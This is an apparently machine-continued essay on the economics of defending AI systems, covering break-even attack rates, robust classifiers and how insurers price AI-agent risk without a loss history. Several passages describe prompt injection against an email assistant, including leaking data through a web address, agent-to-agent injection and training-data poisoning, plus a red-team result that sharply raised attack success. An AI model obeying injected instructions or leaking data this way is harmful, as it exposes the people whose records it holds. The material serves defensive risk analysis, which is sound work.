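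Cheaper automation can make it worthwhile to attack people who were previously not worth the trouble. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that few people would ever see an attack requiring effort for each victim, because most victims aren't worth it. In the distillation campaigns, where automation reduced that effort, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A language model could similarly reduce the effort of prompt injection by studying each target and writing a tailored message. But attackers also need a motive. Hidden attacks in GitHub issues are still very rare, even though posting an issue is free.

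Published attacks have had uneven effects. The stolen hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers released in 2017 soon turned up in two destructive worms, but Google's web scans showed no comparable effect from the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. One likely reason is that the stolen tools worked unmodified on huge numbers of machines, while someone who copies a published prompt still has to find an agent that will read it and can access something worth stealing. Defenders should therefore worry more about a finished tool that works on a common product than about another paper showing that an attack is possible.

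Attackers may also turn to a technique because an easier one has stopped working. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so companies there had to go through resellers, and some of the fraudulent accounts probably exist for that reason. Limits on chip exports could have a similar effect if they make training a model independently more expensive than distilling someone else's. Anthropic argues instead that the limits also restrain distillation, because doing it at large scale needs advanced chips. Most of the easier alternatives to prompt injection still work. Many criminals don't need to learn how to manipulate a model while ordinary software bugs like the one in Langflow remain common. If a company fixes its ordinary bugs, some of its attackers will probably start trying prompt injection.

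## Threat modelling as insurance

One argument for guarding against an attack that nobody has seen is that the defence is like fire insurance. A homeowner who pays premiums for 30 years and never has a fire hasn't wasted the money, because the policy was worth buying given what the homeowner knew each year. By the same reasoning, a firm could sensibly pay to guard against data poisoning that never happens.

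The argument is that a firm should pay for a defence if its cost is small and known in advance, and an attack could cost so much that the firm would not recover. The defence must prevent that loss or make it much less likely, and the chance of an attack must be more than negligible. The firm must also mind one ruinous loss more than a long series of small payments with the same average cost.

The condition about the chance of an attack is easy to leave out, because defenders have the least evidence for it. Without that condition, the argument would justify any affordable defence against any ruinous attack anyone can describe.

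### Why a firm might pay more than its expected loss

A risk-averse firm prefers a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. Economists often model this by assuming the firm's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so each further dollar lost matters more than the one before.

Suppose a firm worth $1 million faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $900,000. Its expected loss is $9,000 a year. The most it would pay for complete protection, P, makes it indifferent between paying and taking the risk:

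ln(1,000,000 − P) = 0.99 × ln(1,000,000) + 0.01 × ln(100,000)

This gives P ≈ $22,800, about two and a half times the expected loss. A firm worth $100 million facing the same attack would pay only about $9,040. The insurance argument therefore justifies paying much more than the expected loss when the loss could ruin the firm, but hardly any more when the firm could absorb it.

The calculation works for a policy that repays the whole loss or a defence that stops every attack. Most defences only make the loss less likely. Economists call this self-protection, and they call reducing the size of the loss self-insurance. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that a more risk-averse buyer always wants more self-insurance but doesn't necessarily want more self-protection.

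If a defence cuts the same $1 million firm's chance of suffering the attack from 1% to 0.5%, it saves $4,500 a year on average, and the firm would pay up to about $10,900 for it. But if the defence cuts the chance from 90% to 80%, the average saving is $90,000 and the firm would pay at most about $24,500, because it will probably suffer the loss anyway and, with only $100,000 left, badly need the money it spent. Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, found that greater risk aversion increases self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough. So the insurance argument can hold for rare attacks, which are the ones people usually apply it to.

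### The break-even rate

A firm that can absorb the loss only has to compare averages. If a defence stops a share e of attacks, and each attack costs L on average, then at r attacks a year it saves r × e × L. It pays for itself when this exceeds its yearly cost C, so the break-even rate is

r* = C ÷ (e × L)

The email firm's break-even rate of 30 attempts a year assumed a perfect defence. If the defence stopped only 60% of attempts, the rate would be 50. The firm could instead count only successful attacks, costing $50,000 each, in which case a perfect defence would break even at 0.6 successes a year. This matches the original rate, since 2% of attempts succeed and 2% of 30 is 0.6, but mixing the two ways of counting would make the result wrong by a factor of 50.

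The usual method instead derives a budget from a rate. In *Security ROI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier considers a shop with a 10% yearly chance of a $10,000 robbery. A measure that cuts the chance by 40% is worth up to $400 a year. He then applies the method to an explosion at a chlorine plant, where the loss might be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion and the yearly chance from one in ten million to one in 100,000. Depending on the guesses, the plant could justify spending anywhere from $10 to $100,000 a year.

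A firm can calculate the break-even rate without guessing the attack rate. It then only has to judge whether the attack rate could plausibly be higher than the break-even rate, which is often much easier than estimating the attack rate itself. Someone who has no idea whether a firm faces two attempts a year or 20 may still be confident that it doesn't face 5,000.

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) estimated how many attacks would justify the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its domestic counterterrorism spending since the September 2001 attacks. They assumed that the extra money halved the risk and that an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing caused $500 million in losses. The spending would then break even only if there would be 300 such attacks a year without any defences. They found 54 cases, many of them small,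 in which Islamist terrorists had planned or committed violence in the country over about twelve years, so they concluded that the increase was probably too large.

Their method works less well for the worst attack they considered, a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station in New York, with a loss of $5 trillion. The break-even rate falls to 0.03 attacks a year, or one every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack very unlikely, but the historical record is too short to show that the rate is below break-even. About 80 years without nuclear terrorism gives a rule-of-three upper limit of nearly 0.04 attacks a year, just above the break-even rate.

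Regulators use the same calculation when they can't estimate benefits. In November 2024 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed cybersecurity rules for railways and pipelines. For freight rail, it estimated a cost of $98 million a year. The rule would break even if it averted one $1 billion incident about every ten years or one $20 billion incident about every 204 years. By the industry estimate TSA cites, a $20 billion incident would mean shutting down all US freight rail for about ten days. If the rule stopped only half of the incidents of either size, they would have to occur twice as often for it to break even. TSA said it believed the benefits were likely to justify the costs, but the break-even figures don't show that, because nobody has two centuries of data on cyberattacks against railways.

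Risk aversion lowers the break-even rate, but a firm still has to judge whether attacks are likely enough to exceed it. If the $1 million firm could stop the $900,000 attack completely for $15,000 a year, the defence would pay for itself on average at a yearly chance of 1.7%. With logarithmic utility, the firm should buy it at any chance above 0.66%.

### When to use a robust classifier

Some defences have a downside every time the system runs, even if nobody attacks it. A robust classifier, trained so that altered inputs rarely fool it, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues modelled this trade-off to support their advice that most companies don't need a robust classifier.

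In their notation, A is the accuracy of the normal classifier and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust. A share p of all predictions are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the normal classifier succeeds. In their equation, attacks on the robust one succeed only as often as it makes ordinary errors, which is 1 − A + z. The two classifiers cost the same when

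c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

Subtracting c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides and moving the attack terms to the left gives

c_a p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z

The left side is what the robust classifier saves on attacks, and the right side is what it costs in extra ordinary errors. Solving for p gives the break-even share of attacks:

p* = c_n z ÷ [c_a(A − z) + c_n z]

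The paper's simplification omits a z from one term, so it is safer to start from the first equation. With 95% accuracy and a loss of two percentage points, p* is 2.1% if an attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, p* is about 0.02%, or one prediction in 4,650.

The ratio of the two costs therefore matters more than anything else in the model. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a bad loan. An ordinary borrower may repay some of it, or a court may recover it, while a fraudster may already have moved the money out of reach. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs could then differ by orders of magnitude, which would make a robust model viable.

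Real attack shares could easily fall between the two thresholds. In the phishing data that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, at most about one page in a thousand both seemed to use deliberate tricks against the detector and left it uncertain. If the attack share were 0.1%, a robust classifier with these accuracies would be worthwhile if a successful attack cost more than about 21 times as much as an ordinary error. This assumes that the classifier would stop tricks such as blurred and cropped logos, which training against subtle pixel changes might not achieve.

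Other assumptions raise the threshold, p*. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If attacks on the normal classifier succeed at that rate, p* rises to about 7% with equal costs and 0.08% when an attack costs 100 times as much.

Training costs matter most for a company that makes few predictions. Raff and colleagues note that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Suppose it adds $50,000 a year and an ordinary error costs $1. The extra cost then raises the equal-cost threshold from 2.1% to 2.6% for a company that makes ten million predictions a year, and to 55% for one that makes 100,000.

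A company can compare its own traffic with the threshold by auditing a random sample of predictions, which Raff and colleagues recommend in any case. By the rule of three, finding no attacks in about 143 audited predictions would put p below 2.1%. Putting it below 0.02% would take about 14,000 predictions with no attacks. Both figures assume that the auditors can recognise an attack.

The equation also compares the robust classifier only with doing nothing, but another defence may be cheaper. Raff and colleagues describe criminals who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints or, better, having people register in person and issuing them a cryptographic key. Neither requires a more robust face classifier.

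A cheaper defence raises the break-even rate of a more expensive one. Suppose the email firm could stop 80% of attempts for $5,000 a year by making staff approve certain actions. That would break even at about six attempts a year. The $30,000 defence would cost $25,000 more and stop only an additional 20% of attempts, so its break-even rate would rise from 30 attempts a year to 125.

### Where a defence differs from a policy

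An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. A defence doesn't pool or transfer risk, so if it fails, the firm bears the whole loss in addition to what it spent on the defence.

Another difference is that an insurance premium gives the customer a rough idea of the risk when insurers have long records of claims, as they do for house fires. A vendor's price depends on what the product costs to make and what customers will pay. If the email firm treated the $30,000 price as evidence that it faced about 30 attempts a year, it would be mistaking its break-even rate for an estimate of the actual rate.

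A defence may also stop far fewer attacks than its buyer expects, especially once attackers adapt. If it stopped only 10% of them, the email firm's break-even rate would be 300 attempts a year. And the purchase price may leave out delays and disruption. Schneier supposes that airport security adds 30 minutes to each of the 760 million passenger boardings in the United States in 2007, which comes to about 43,000 years of waiting. Defences for an AI assistant might similarly block legitimate emails or require staff to spend time approving harmless actions.

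The most serious difference is that the list of conceivable attacks is endless. A homeowner can buy one policy that covers fire, storms and burst pipes, but a firm that buys a separate defence for each attack can spend its whole budget on small premiums. The $1 million firm would pay up to $22,800 to remove one ruinous risk of 1% a year. Paying that much for each of 44 such risks would use up its entire $1 million.

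Combining the probabilities exposes the mistake. If the 44 attacks were independent and each had a 1% chance of ruining the firm in a given year, the firm would have a 36% chance of ruin every year. More than a third of similar firms would fail each year, and people would notice even if they couldn't identify the attacks responsible. So most of the 44 estimates must be too high. A defender who can't measure any single rate can still check that the estimates together don't predict far more ruin than actually happens.

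### A ceiling on security spending

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) contains the best-known economic model of security budgets. Gordon and Loeb concluded from it that a firm should usually spend much less than its expected loss. They assume that each further dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

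Suppose a firm's expected loss is $400,000 and the chance of a breach falls in proportion to 1/(1 + x/100,000), where x is the number of dollars it spends on security. The first $100,000 halves the expected loss to $200,000. After that, each further dollar saves less than a dollar, so the firm should spend $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss. For two broad families of such curves, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the original expected loss.

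People still use the 37% figure as a benchmark for security budgets, as Active Cyber (2026) reports, but it is not a general law. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves that meet all the original conditions and justify spending up to 50%, and got arbitrarily close to 100% by dropping one technical condition about smoothness. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, acknowledges these exceptions and cites mathematicians who extended the 37% result to many other curves.

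The proof also assumes that a firm can buy security in small amounts with no additional fixed cost, but the email firm's vendor sells one product at one price. At 31 attempts a year, the expected loss would be $31,000, and it would be worth paying $30,000 to remove all of it, even though that is 97% of the expected loss.

A larger problem is that applying the rule requires knowing the expected loss. The email firm knows only that its expected loss is between $1,000 and $1 million a year, so the ceiling is between about $370 and $368,000.

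Gordon and Loeb also show that the most vulnerable system isn't always the best one to protect, because reducing its vulnerability can be very expensive. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the chance that an attack succeeds is between about 10% and 70%. The exact range depends on the curve they chose. So a laboratory success rate of 90% is not in itself a reason to buy a defence. The buyer also needs to know how far the defence would reduce that rate.

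### Worst-case thinking and the case for precaution

Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, criticises the habit of imagining the worst outcome and acting as if it were certain. He objects that it counts only half of the costs and benefits, and that it wrongly requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible. It can also support opposite conclusions, since a nuclear power plant might melt down, but a country without one might run short of power. It also rewards ignorance, because the less people know about a danger, the more freely they can imagine it. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* similarly accuses US officials of neglecting probability by concentrating on worst cases.

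These objections are convincing against the version of the insurance argument that ignores how likely an attack is, because a firm cannot decide what to do from worst cases alone. A security team might say that a hijacked assistant could leak every customer record, but a sales team could reply that without the assistant the firm will lose its customers to faster rivals and close.

Someone can argue for precaution without treating the worst case as certain, though. If the loss is large enough, the break-even rate can be so low that the available evidence can't rule out attacks happening more often than that. Gordon and Loeb exclude this situation by assuming that the firm is risk-neutral and the loss is not catastrophic, and they say that a risk-averse firm should spend more. They also count only the firm's own losses. The 2016 guide describes an extension that includes harm to other people,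 which matters when much of the damage from a leak falls on the customers whose records were exposed.

Schneier also says that whoever proposes a change should bear the burden of proof. With AI systems, the change is often the new system itself. By that standard, a firm should have to show that connecting an assistant to its customer records is safe enough before doing so, even if its security team can't prove that an attack is coming.

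Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest way into a company that improves only its ordinary security, so they recommend that companies at least include robustness in their long-term plans. They advise governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products to take robustness seriously now. If attempts are rare today, a firm has good reason to put off a defence it could install in a week, but less reason to put off one that would take two years to build.

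These arguments favour measures that limit the damage from many attacks at once, but they don't justify a long list of separate precautions. Suppose a single successful attack on the email assistant could copy the whole customer database and cost $5 million. The $30,000 defence would then break even at one successful attack in 167 years, and the firm could not tell from any incident log whether the true rate was lower. If the firm instead restricted the assistant to a few records a day, it would reduce the loss from any attack through the assistant, including attacks nobody has thought of. Economists call this self-insurance, so the more the firm fears ruin, the more it should be willing to pay for it.

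## How insurers price AI risk without a loss history

Insurers that cover AI systems lack the same base rate as the email firm, but they still have to price every policy. Some of them faced the same problem with cyber insurance, which they began selling before they had any claims to learn from.

### How a premium is built

An insurer starts from its expected loss on a policy, which is the chance of a claim times the average cost of one. It adds a loading for uncertainty, so that it can survive a bad year, and then enough to cover expenses and profit:

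premium = (expected loss + uncertainty loading) ÷ (1 − share of premium kept for expenses and profit)

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, gives an example of a price with no separate loading for uncertainty. An insurer assumed a 0.20% chance that a customer would claim for a computer attack and an average claim of $49,800, so its expected loss was $99.60. It kept 35% of the premium, so it charged $99.60 ÷ 0.65, or about $153.

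Insurers normally use past claims to estimate both the chance of a claim and its average cost. Without past claims, the cost is easier to estimate than the chance. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that a data breach or a copyright violation creates much the same legal exposure whether a chatbot or an employee is responsible. The chance of a claim from an attack depends on the attempt rate. If an insurer kept 35% of the premium and used the email firm's own range of expected losses, it could charge anything from about $1,500 to $1.5 million a year.

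The uncertainty loading depends on how much total claims vary. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which adds a fraction of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The firm worth $1 million has a 1% yearly chance of losing $900,000 and would pay at most $22,800 for protection. For this firm alone, the worst 5% of cases average a loss of $180,000. A fraction of 0.3 therefore adds $54,000 to the expected loss of $9,000, and the firm wouldn't buy at the resulting $63,000.

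An insurer with 1,000 such customers expects ten claims a year, and about 17 in the worst 5% of years if the attacks are independent. Those 17 claims cost about $15,300 per customer, so the loading falls to $4,600. Dividing by 0.65 then gives a premium of about $20,900, which the firm would pay. Pooling makes the sale possible, but only if most customers don't suffer the same attack in the same year.

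### The first prices for cyber insurance

US insurers generally have to file their policies and prices with state regulators, and some filings explain how the insurer chose its prices. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), the full study behind the slides, examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Fifty-six contained an explanation, and in many of these the insurer began by admitting that it had no credible loss data.

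Without a loss history, the insurers based their prices on published surveys, rates from other kinds of insurance, competitors' prices and the judgement of their underwriters (the staff who decide whom to insure and on what terms). One insurer had received no claims in three years. Another based its claims trend on ten years of claims against people who manage other people's money, because it expected cyber claims to develop in a similar way. A third combined a 2011 survey of computer crime with repair costs from several sources, including a 2003 business journal.

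Insurers commonly copied competitors' prices, and insurance professionals told Romanosky and colleagues that this was appropriate. Copying may be good business, but it makes the market price weak evidence about risk, because if five insurers copy a sixth, all six prices reflect one insurer's guess.

Of 69 distinct price schedules, 19 charged a flat rate regardless of the customer's size or security, although four of these made a rough adjustment for hazard. The other 50 started from a base rate and adjusted it, and 39 of them took some account of the customer's security. In one schedule, the starting price for a company with assets of up to $100 million was $5,000 for $1 million of cover and 4.786 times that, or $23,930, for $10 million. Another schedule multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if the customer had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if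 it did neither. With so few claims, insurers had little way to check whether customers who had a policy and reviewed it were that much safer.

Insurers' questionnaires had more questions about the data a company held than about its technology, and only one included a question about its security budget. This was probably sensible, because an applicant can accurately report how many customer records it holds, and that number mostly determines the loss from each successful attack. Nobody could have said much about how often attackers would try.

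Insurers can sometimes estimate the frequency of a rare event well without many claims. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated roughly one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time gave a figure of one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. But those insurers sent engineers to inspect a small number of plants that changed slowly, whereas AI assistants are far more numerous and their owners can change them overnight.

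### Whether security requirements reduced losses

An insurer can also try to reduce how often its customers suffer losses, even without knowing that rate, by refusing customers with poor security or charging them more. Cyber insurers now commonly require measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and some offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

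The evidence that this reduced losses is mixed, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical. One reason is that insurance can encourage crime, because a ransomware gang may earn more when an insurer helps the victim pay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) found that most policies still encouraged customers to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one.

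Trout and colleagues, however, point to differences between insurers. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the best-performing quartile paid out about 29% of premiums in claims, more than 20% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They conclude that better customer selection, required safeguards and advice must have contributed to these differences.

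But if ransomware had raised every insurer's claims by the same proportion, the gap in percentage points would have grown anyway. An insurer can also lower its payouts by choosing customers who were already secure, which doesn't make anyone safer. Trout and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a German survey, in which losses among insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Even so, businesses that buy insurance may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to their insurer's requirements.

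Insurance may even have made the base rate harder to learn. Trout and colleagues describe evidence that companies and insurers sometimes suppress investigation findings because a frank account of what went wrong could help someone sue.

### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

Most policies that might pay for an AI loss don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they dislike it because they never charged for the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add three AI exclusions to general liability policies, which cover harm to other people. Verisk, which supplies insurers with standard policy wording, wrote the exclusions.

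| Form | Cover removed when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. The email assistant clearly fits this definition, but a malware detector that only sorts files probably doesn't, so the forms might not affect a loss from an evasion attack. Some insurers have filed their own wording. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warns that the definitions don't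 separate a company's internal AI tools from services it buys, which could make the exclusions very broad when someone files a claim.

Nobody has published a count of policies that carry the AI exclusion forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, didn't know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer interviewed for the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back for fear of losing customers. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators had approved over 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers filed, but approval only permits an insurer to use the wording.

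The exclusions are also poor evidence that attacks are common. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so an insurer could want an exclusion even if it expected no prompt injection attacks. And the three forms apply to general liability policies, while a company whose customer database was stolen would more likely claim on a cyber policy.

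A few insurers sell explicit AI cover, either as an addition to a cyber policy, often with its own lower limit, or as a separate policy. The separate policies cover risks such as invented answers, data leaks, copyright infringement and reputational damage, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

Insurers appear to have few past claims to learn from. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no histories of settled claims for AI agents existed yet. Insurers may still have paid for attacks on AI systems. If a hijacked assistant leaked customer records, for example, the company might claim under its cyber policy, and the insurer could record the incident as an ordinary data breach.

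### Test scores in place of claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is a plan for pricing insurance for AI agents before a loss history exists. Its 37 authors include staff of large insurers, AI companies and universities. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells this kind of insurance and maintains one of the technical standards that the report compares. The report discloses this conflict of interest.

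Trout and colleagues would price AI risk by multiplying the cost of an incident, its probability per unit of use and the amount of use. They would then adjust the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance of many claims at once, and divide by one minus the profit margin. In place of claims data, they would use two kinds of test. Performance evaluations measure how often the system fails on realistic tasks. In red teaming, testers attack the system to find out how much damage it could do.

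Tests have two advantages over claims. They measure the customer's own system, whereas an industry average would hide the difference between a well-guarded assistant and a poorly guarded one built on the same model. They also describe the system as it is now. Trout and colleagues expect pricing models built on claims to lag, because a claim can take a year or more to influence prices, while the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks eight times as long after a year.

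This method suits accidents much better than attacks. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year and invents a refund policy in 0.01% of realistic tests. The insurer can expect about ten invented policies a year, because every question is an opportunity for the mistake. If the same chatbot follows 2% of injected instructions, the insurer still needs to know how many injections will arrive, which it can't infer from the number of ordinary questions. Red teaming helps estimate the conditional success rate and the loss per success, but neither red teaming nor realistic testing measures the attempt rate.

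Test scores can also go out of date as quickly as claims data. Gray Swan's better-trained attacker raised the success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% without any change to the model. An insurer that priced a policy from the first figure would have charged about one thirty-fourth of the premium implied by the second.

### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues also tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use, as road-safety researchers do when they count deaths per mile driven. In the report's first appendix, they built one index of incidents and one of use, and set both to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages press and public reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about harmful content and banned accounts. The use index averages user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending, with double weight on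 spending.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen to about 20% of its starting value (3.77 ÷ 19.26). With any one source removed, the ratio still fell, ending between 11% and 31% of its starting value. It showed a clear decline in 44 of the 45 versions tried with one or two sources removed.

But removing sources one at a time doesn't correct a bias that most of them share. The incident index combines actual harms, misuse that a company blocked and accusations in court. Newer models also process far more text for the same question, which inflates the use index. Trout and colleagues found that the ratio of incidents to use at OpenAI alone fell by only about 12% from 2024 to 2025. They call the overall result directional because it rests on three yearly data points.

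The ratio's more basic problem for a defender is that it mostly reflects what users and models do wrong, not how often outsiders attack. Incidents also nearly quadrupled while the ratio fell, so even if the ratio were accurate, a company whose own use grew as fast as the index would have little reason to expect fewer incidents.

### When one failure produces many claims

Insurers also worry about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues say that over 80% of deployments depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Elsewhere they give the same figure as the three companies' share of the market for models that businesses reach through a provider's service, a narrower measure that excludes companies running open models themselves. Either way, one weakness in a popular model could affect thousands of the same insurer's customers.

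Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies doesn't solve this. Let q be the yearly chance of a shared failure, I the average loss per policy in an ordinary year and S the average loss when the shared failure happens. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

The formula no longer includes the number of policies, so selling more of them doesn't reduce the risk per policy. If q is 1%, I is $9,000 and S is $900,000, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) stays near $89,000 per policy. With 1,000 independent customers and no shared failure, it would be about $2,800. If a shared failure hit all 1,000 customers, the insurer would owe $900 million that year after collecting about $21 million in premiums.

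Some attacks on AI systems could have this effect. Trout and colleagues mention poisoned training data that reaches several developers, and prompt injections that spread from agent to agent. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss. Developers repair flaws quickly, and many companies keep a second provider ready. A second provider would help a customer whose model stops working, but not a customer whose records an attacker has copied.

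For now, insurers handle accumulation risk by setting limits in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding failures that originate with the model provider. This exclusion could cause disputes over prompt injection. The provider is responsible for the model's inability to separate instructions from other text, but the customer chose to give the assistant access to its records. An insurer would need detailed logs to settle the dispute, and a web page that carried the injection might have changed or disappeared by then.

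### Pricing from what agents do

Xu and colleagues propose pricing policies from traces, which are records of each step an agent took. Their method sorts the steps into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It scores each step mainly on whether anyone could undo it, but also on how much it could affect and how clearly the agent caused the result. It then combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim. The customer's assets matter because the same deletion might cost nothing in a test environment but a great deal at a bank.

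This pricing method reduced the average pricing error on simulated customers from $17,700, when every customer of a product paid the same price, to $569. The researchers' own rules generated the losses that the prices had to match, which makes the improvement less impressive. Experts accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels, but Xu and colleagues say this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On real coding records, the risk score was only modestly better than chance at picking out dangerous runs (0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

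The records were more useful for deciding when to intervene. On 1,000 real coding runs, reviewing or isolating the riskiest cut the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, while better pricing alone left it unchanged. This approach required reviewing 18.8% of runs, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that achieved the same protection.

Unlike test scores, activity records show what an agent does in its real job. But records from a period without attacks are weak evidence of how the agent would behave under attack, so an insurer would still need red teaming. The scoring also assumes that an agent can't cause a loss by reading alone, but an injected instruction can leak data through a step that looks like reading, such as opening a web address that contains the stolen text.

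Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, meaning fixed tasks and restricted permissions, and don't consider a general-purpose agent insurable on its own. Without those restrictions, an insurer can't gather enough comparable records to learn from.

### What a defender can borrow

The insurers' tools most useful to a defender are those that don't require an attack rate. A policy limit caps what the insurer can lose, and the email firm can do something similar by restricting how many records its assistant may open each day. An exclusion works differently for a defender, because an insurer can use policy wording to leave the loss with the customer, but the firm has nobody to leave it with. To exclude fraudulent payments, for example, the firm has to block the assistant's access to the payment system.

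A firm can also adopt the safeguards that insurers require. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: process material from strangers, access private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The email assistant already does the first two, so under the rule it shouldn't send messages outside the firm by itself, however often the firm is attacked.

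Like insurers that reprice often, the firm can redo its expected-loss estimate whenever it changes the model or the assistant's permissions. Some AI standards already require new tests every quarter. A higher attack success rate lowers the break-even rate, so a new test result could change the firm's decision about the $30,000 defence.

A single firm can't pool its risk the way an insurer can. An insurer can misjudge most of its customers and still make money if its average is right, and if the average is wrong it can raise prices the next year. A single firm might not survive its first mistake. The insurer also learns about attack rates much faster. If 1,000 similar, independent customers go a year without a successful attack, and they would have noticed one, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% per firm per year. A firm watching only its own systems would need 1,000 years without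 a successful attack to reach the same bound.

However, firms can share records without sharing losses. After premiums rose in the 1970s, US anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling confidential malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that experts widely credit the project with a large part of the improvement. The major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021. Companies that run similar AI assistants could pool their logs without waiting for insurers.

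## The objection that threat models serve vendors

Until companies pool their logs, much of what a defender reads about attacks on AI systems will come from firms that sell defences. These firms name the threats, rate their severity, collect data from their customers' traffic and publish the counts. A sceptic can object that these firms profit when attacks look common, and that nobody can prove them wrong without a base rate.

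Unit 42's March 2026 study is an example of one company describing a threat, measuring it with private data, rating its severity and selling the remedy. Unit 42 wrote that prompt injection on web pages was no longer just a theory and was "being actively weaponized". It rated severity by what attackers wanted because, as it acknowledged, defenders have little visibility into which techniques succeed. It concluded that defenders need "proactive, web-scale capabilities" to detect prompt injection, and then listed four products from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks.

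This can happen even if everyone is honest. Analysts who look at malicious pages all day may overestimate how common such pages are, and a company is more likely to publicise a striking finding than a dull one.

Customers can't easily correct an exaggerated attack rate from their own experience. Suppose the vendor tells the email firm that similar companies face 200 attempts a year, when the true number is 20. The firm buys the $30,000 defence expecting it to prevent $200,000 in losses, but it prevents only $20,000. If the defence works, the firm has no losses in either case, so a year without losses seems to show that the money was well spent.

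### Why no observation can show that a defence is unnecessary

The difficulty would exist even if nobody sold defences. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that no observation could disprove a claim that a defence is necessary.

Herley's argument starts from the set of all systems that will never suffer a bad outcome. A breach shows that a system is outside this set, but nothing can show that a system is in it, because it could still be breached later. Herley had used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, and by his own argument that doesn't show the password is secure.

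Calling a defence necessary means that every secure system has it. A critic could refute this only by finding a secure system without the defence, and nobody can identify a secure system. The claim that a defence is sufficient is much easier to refute, since one breach of a system that has it is enough.

Recommended defences therefore accumulate, because each new attack, or even speculation about one, is a reason to add a defence, and no observation is a reason to remove one. Herley calls this a "ratchet". One of his examples is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. For 100 accounts, that means memorising 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as learning the first 1,362 decimal places of pi. People can't follow all such advice, and they have no good way to decide what to skip. In a survey he cites, 231 security experts disagreed greatly about which recommendations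 mattered most.

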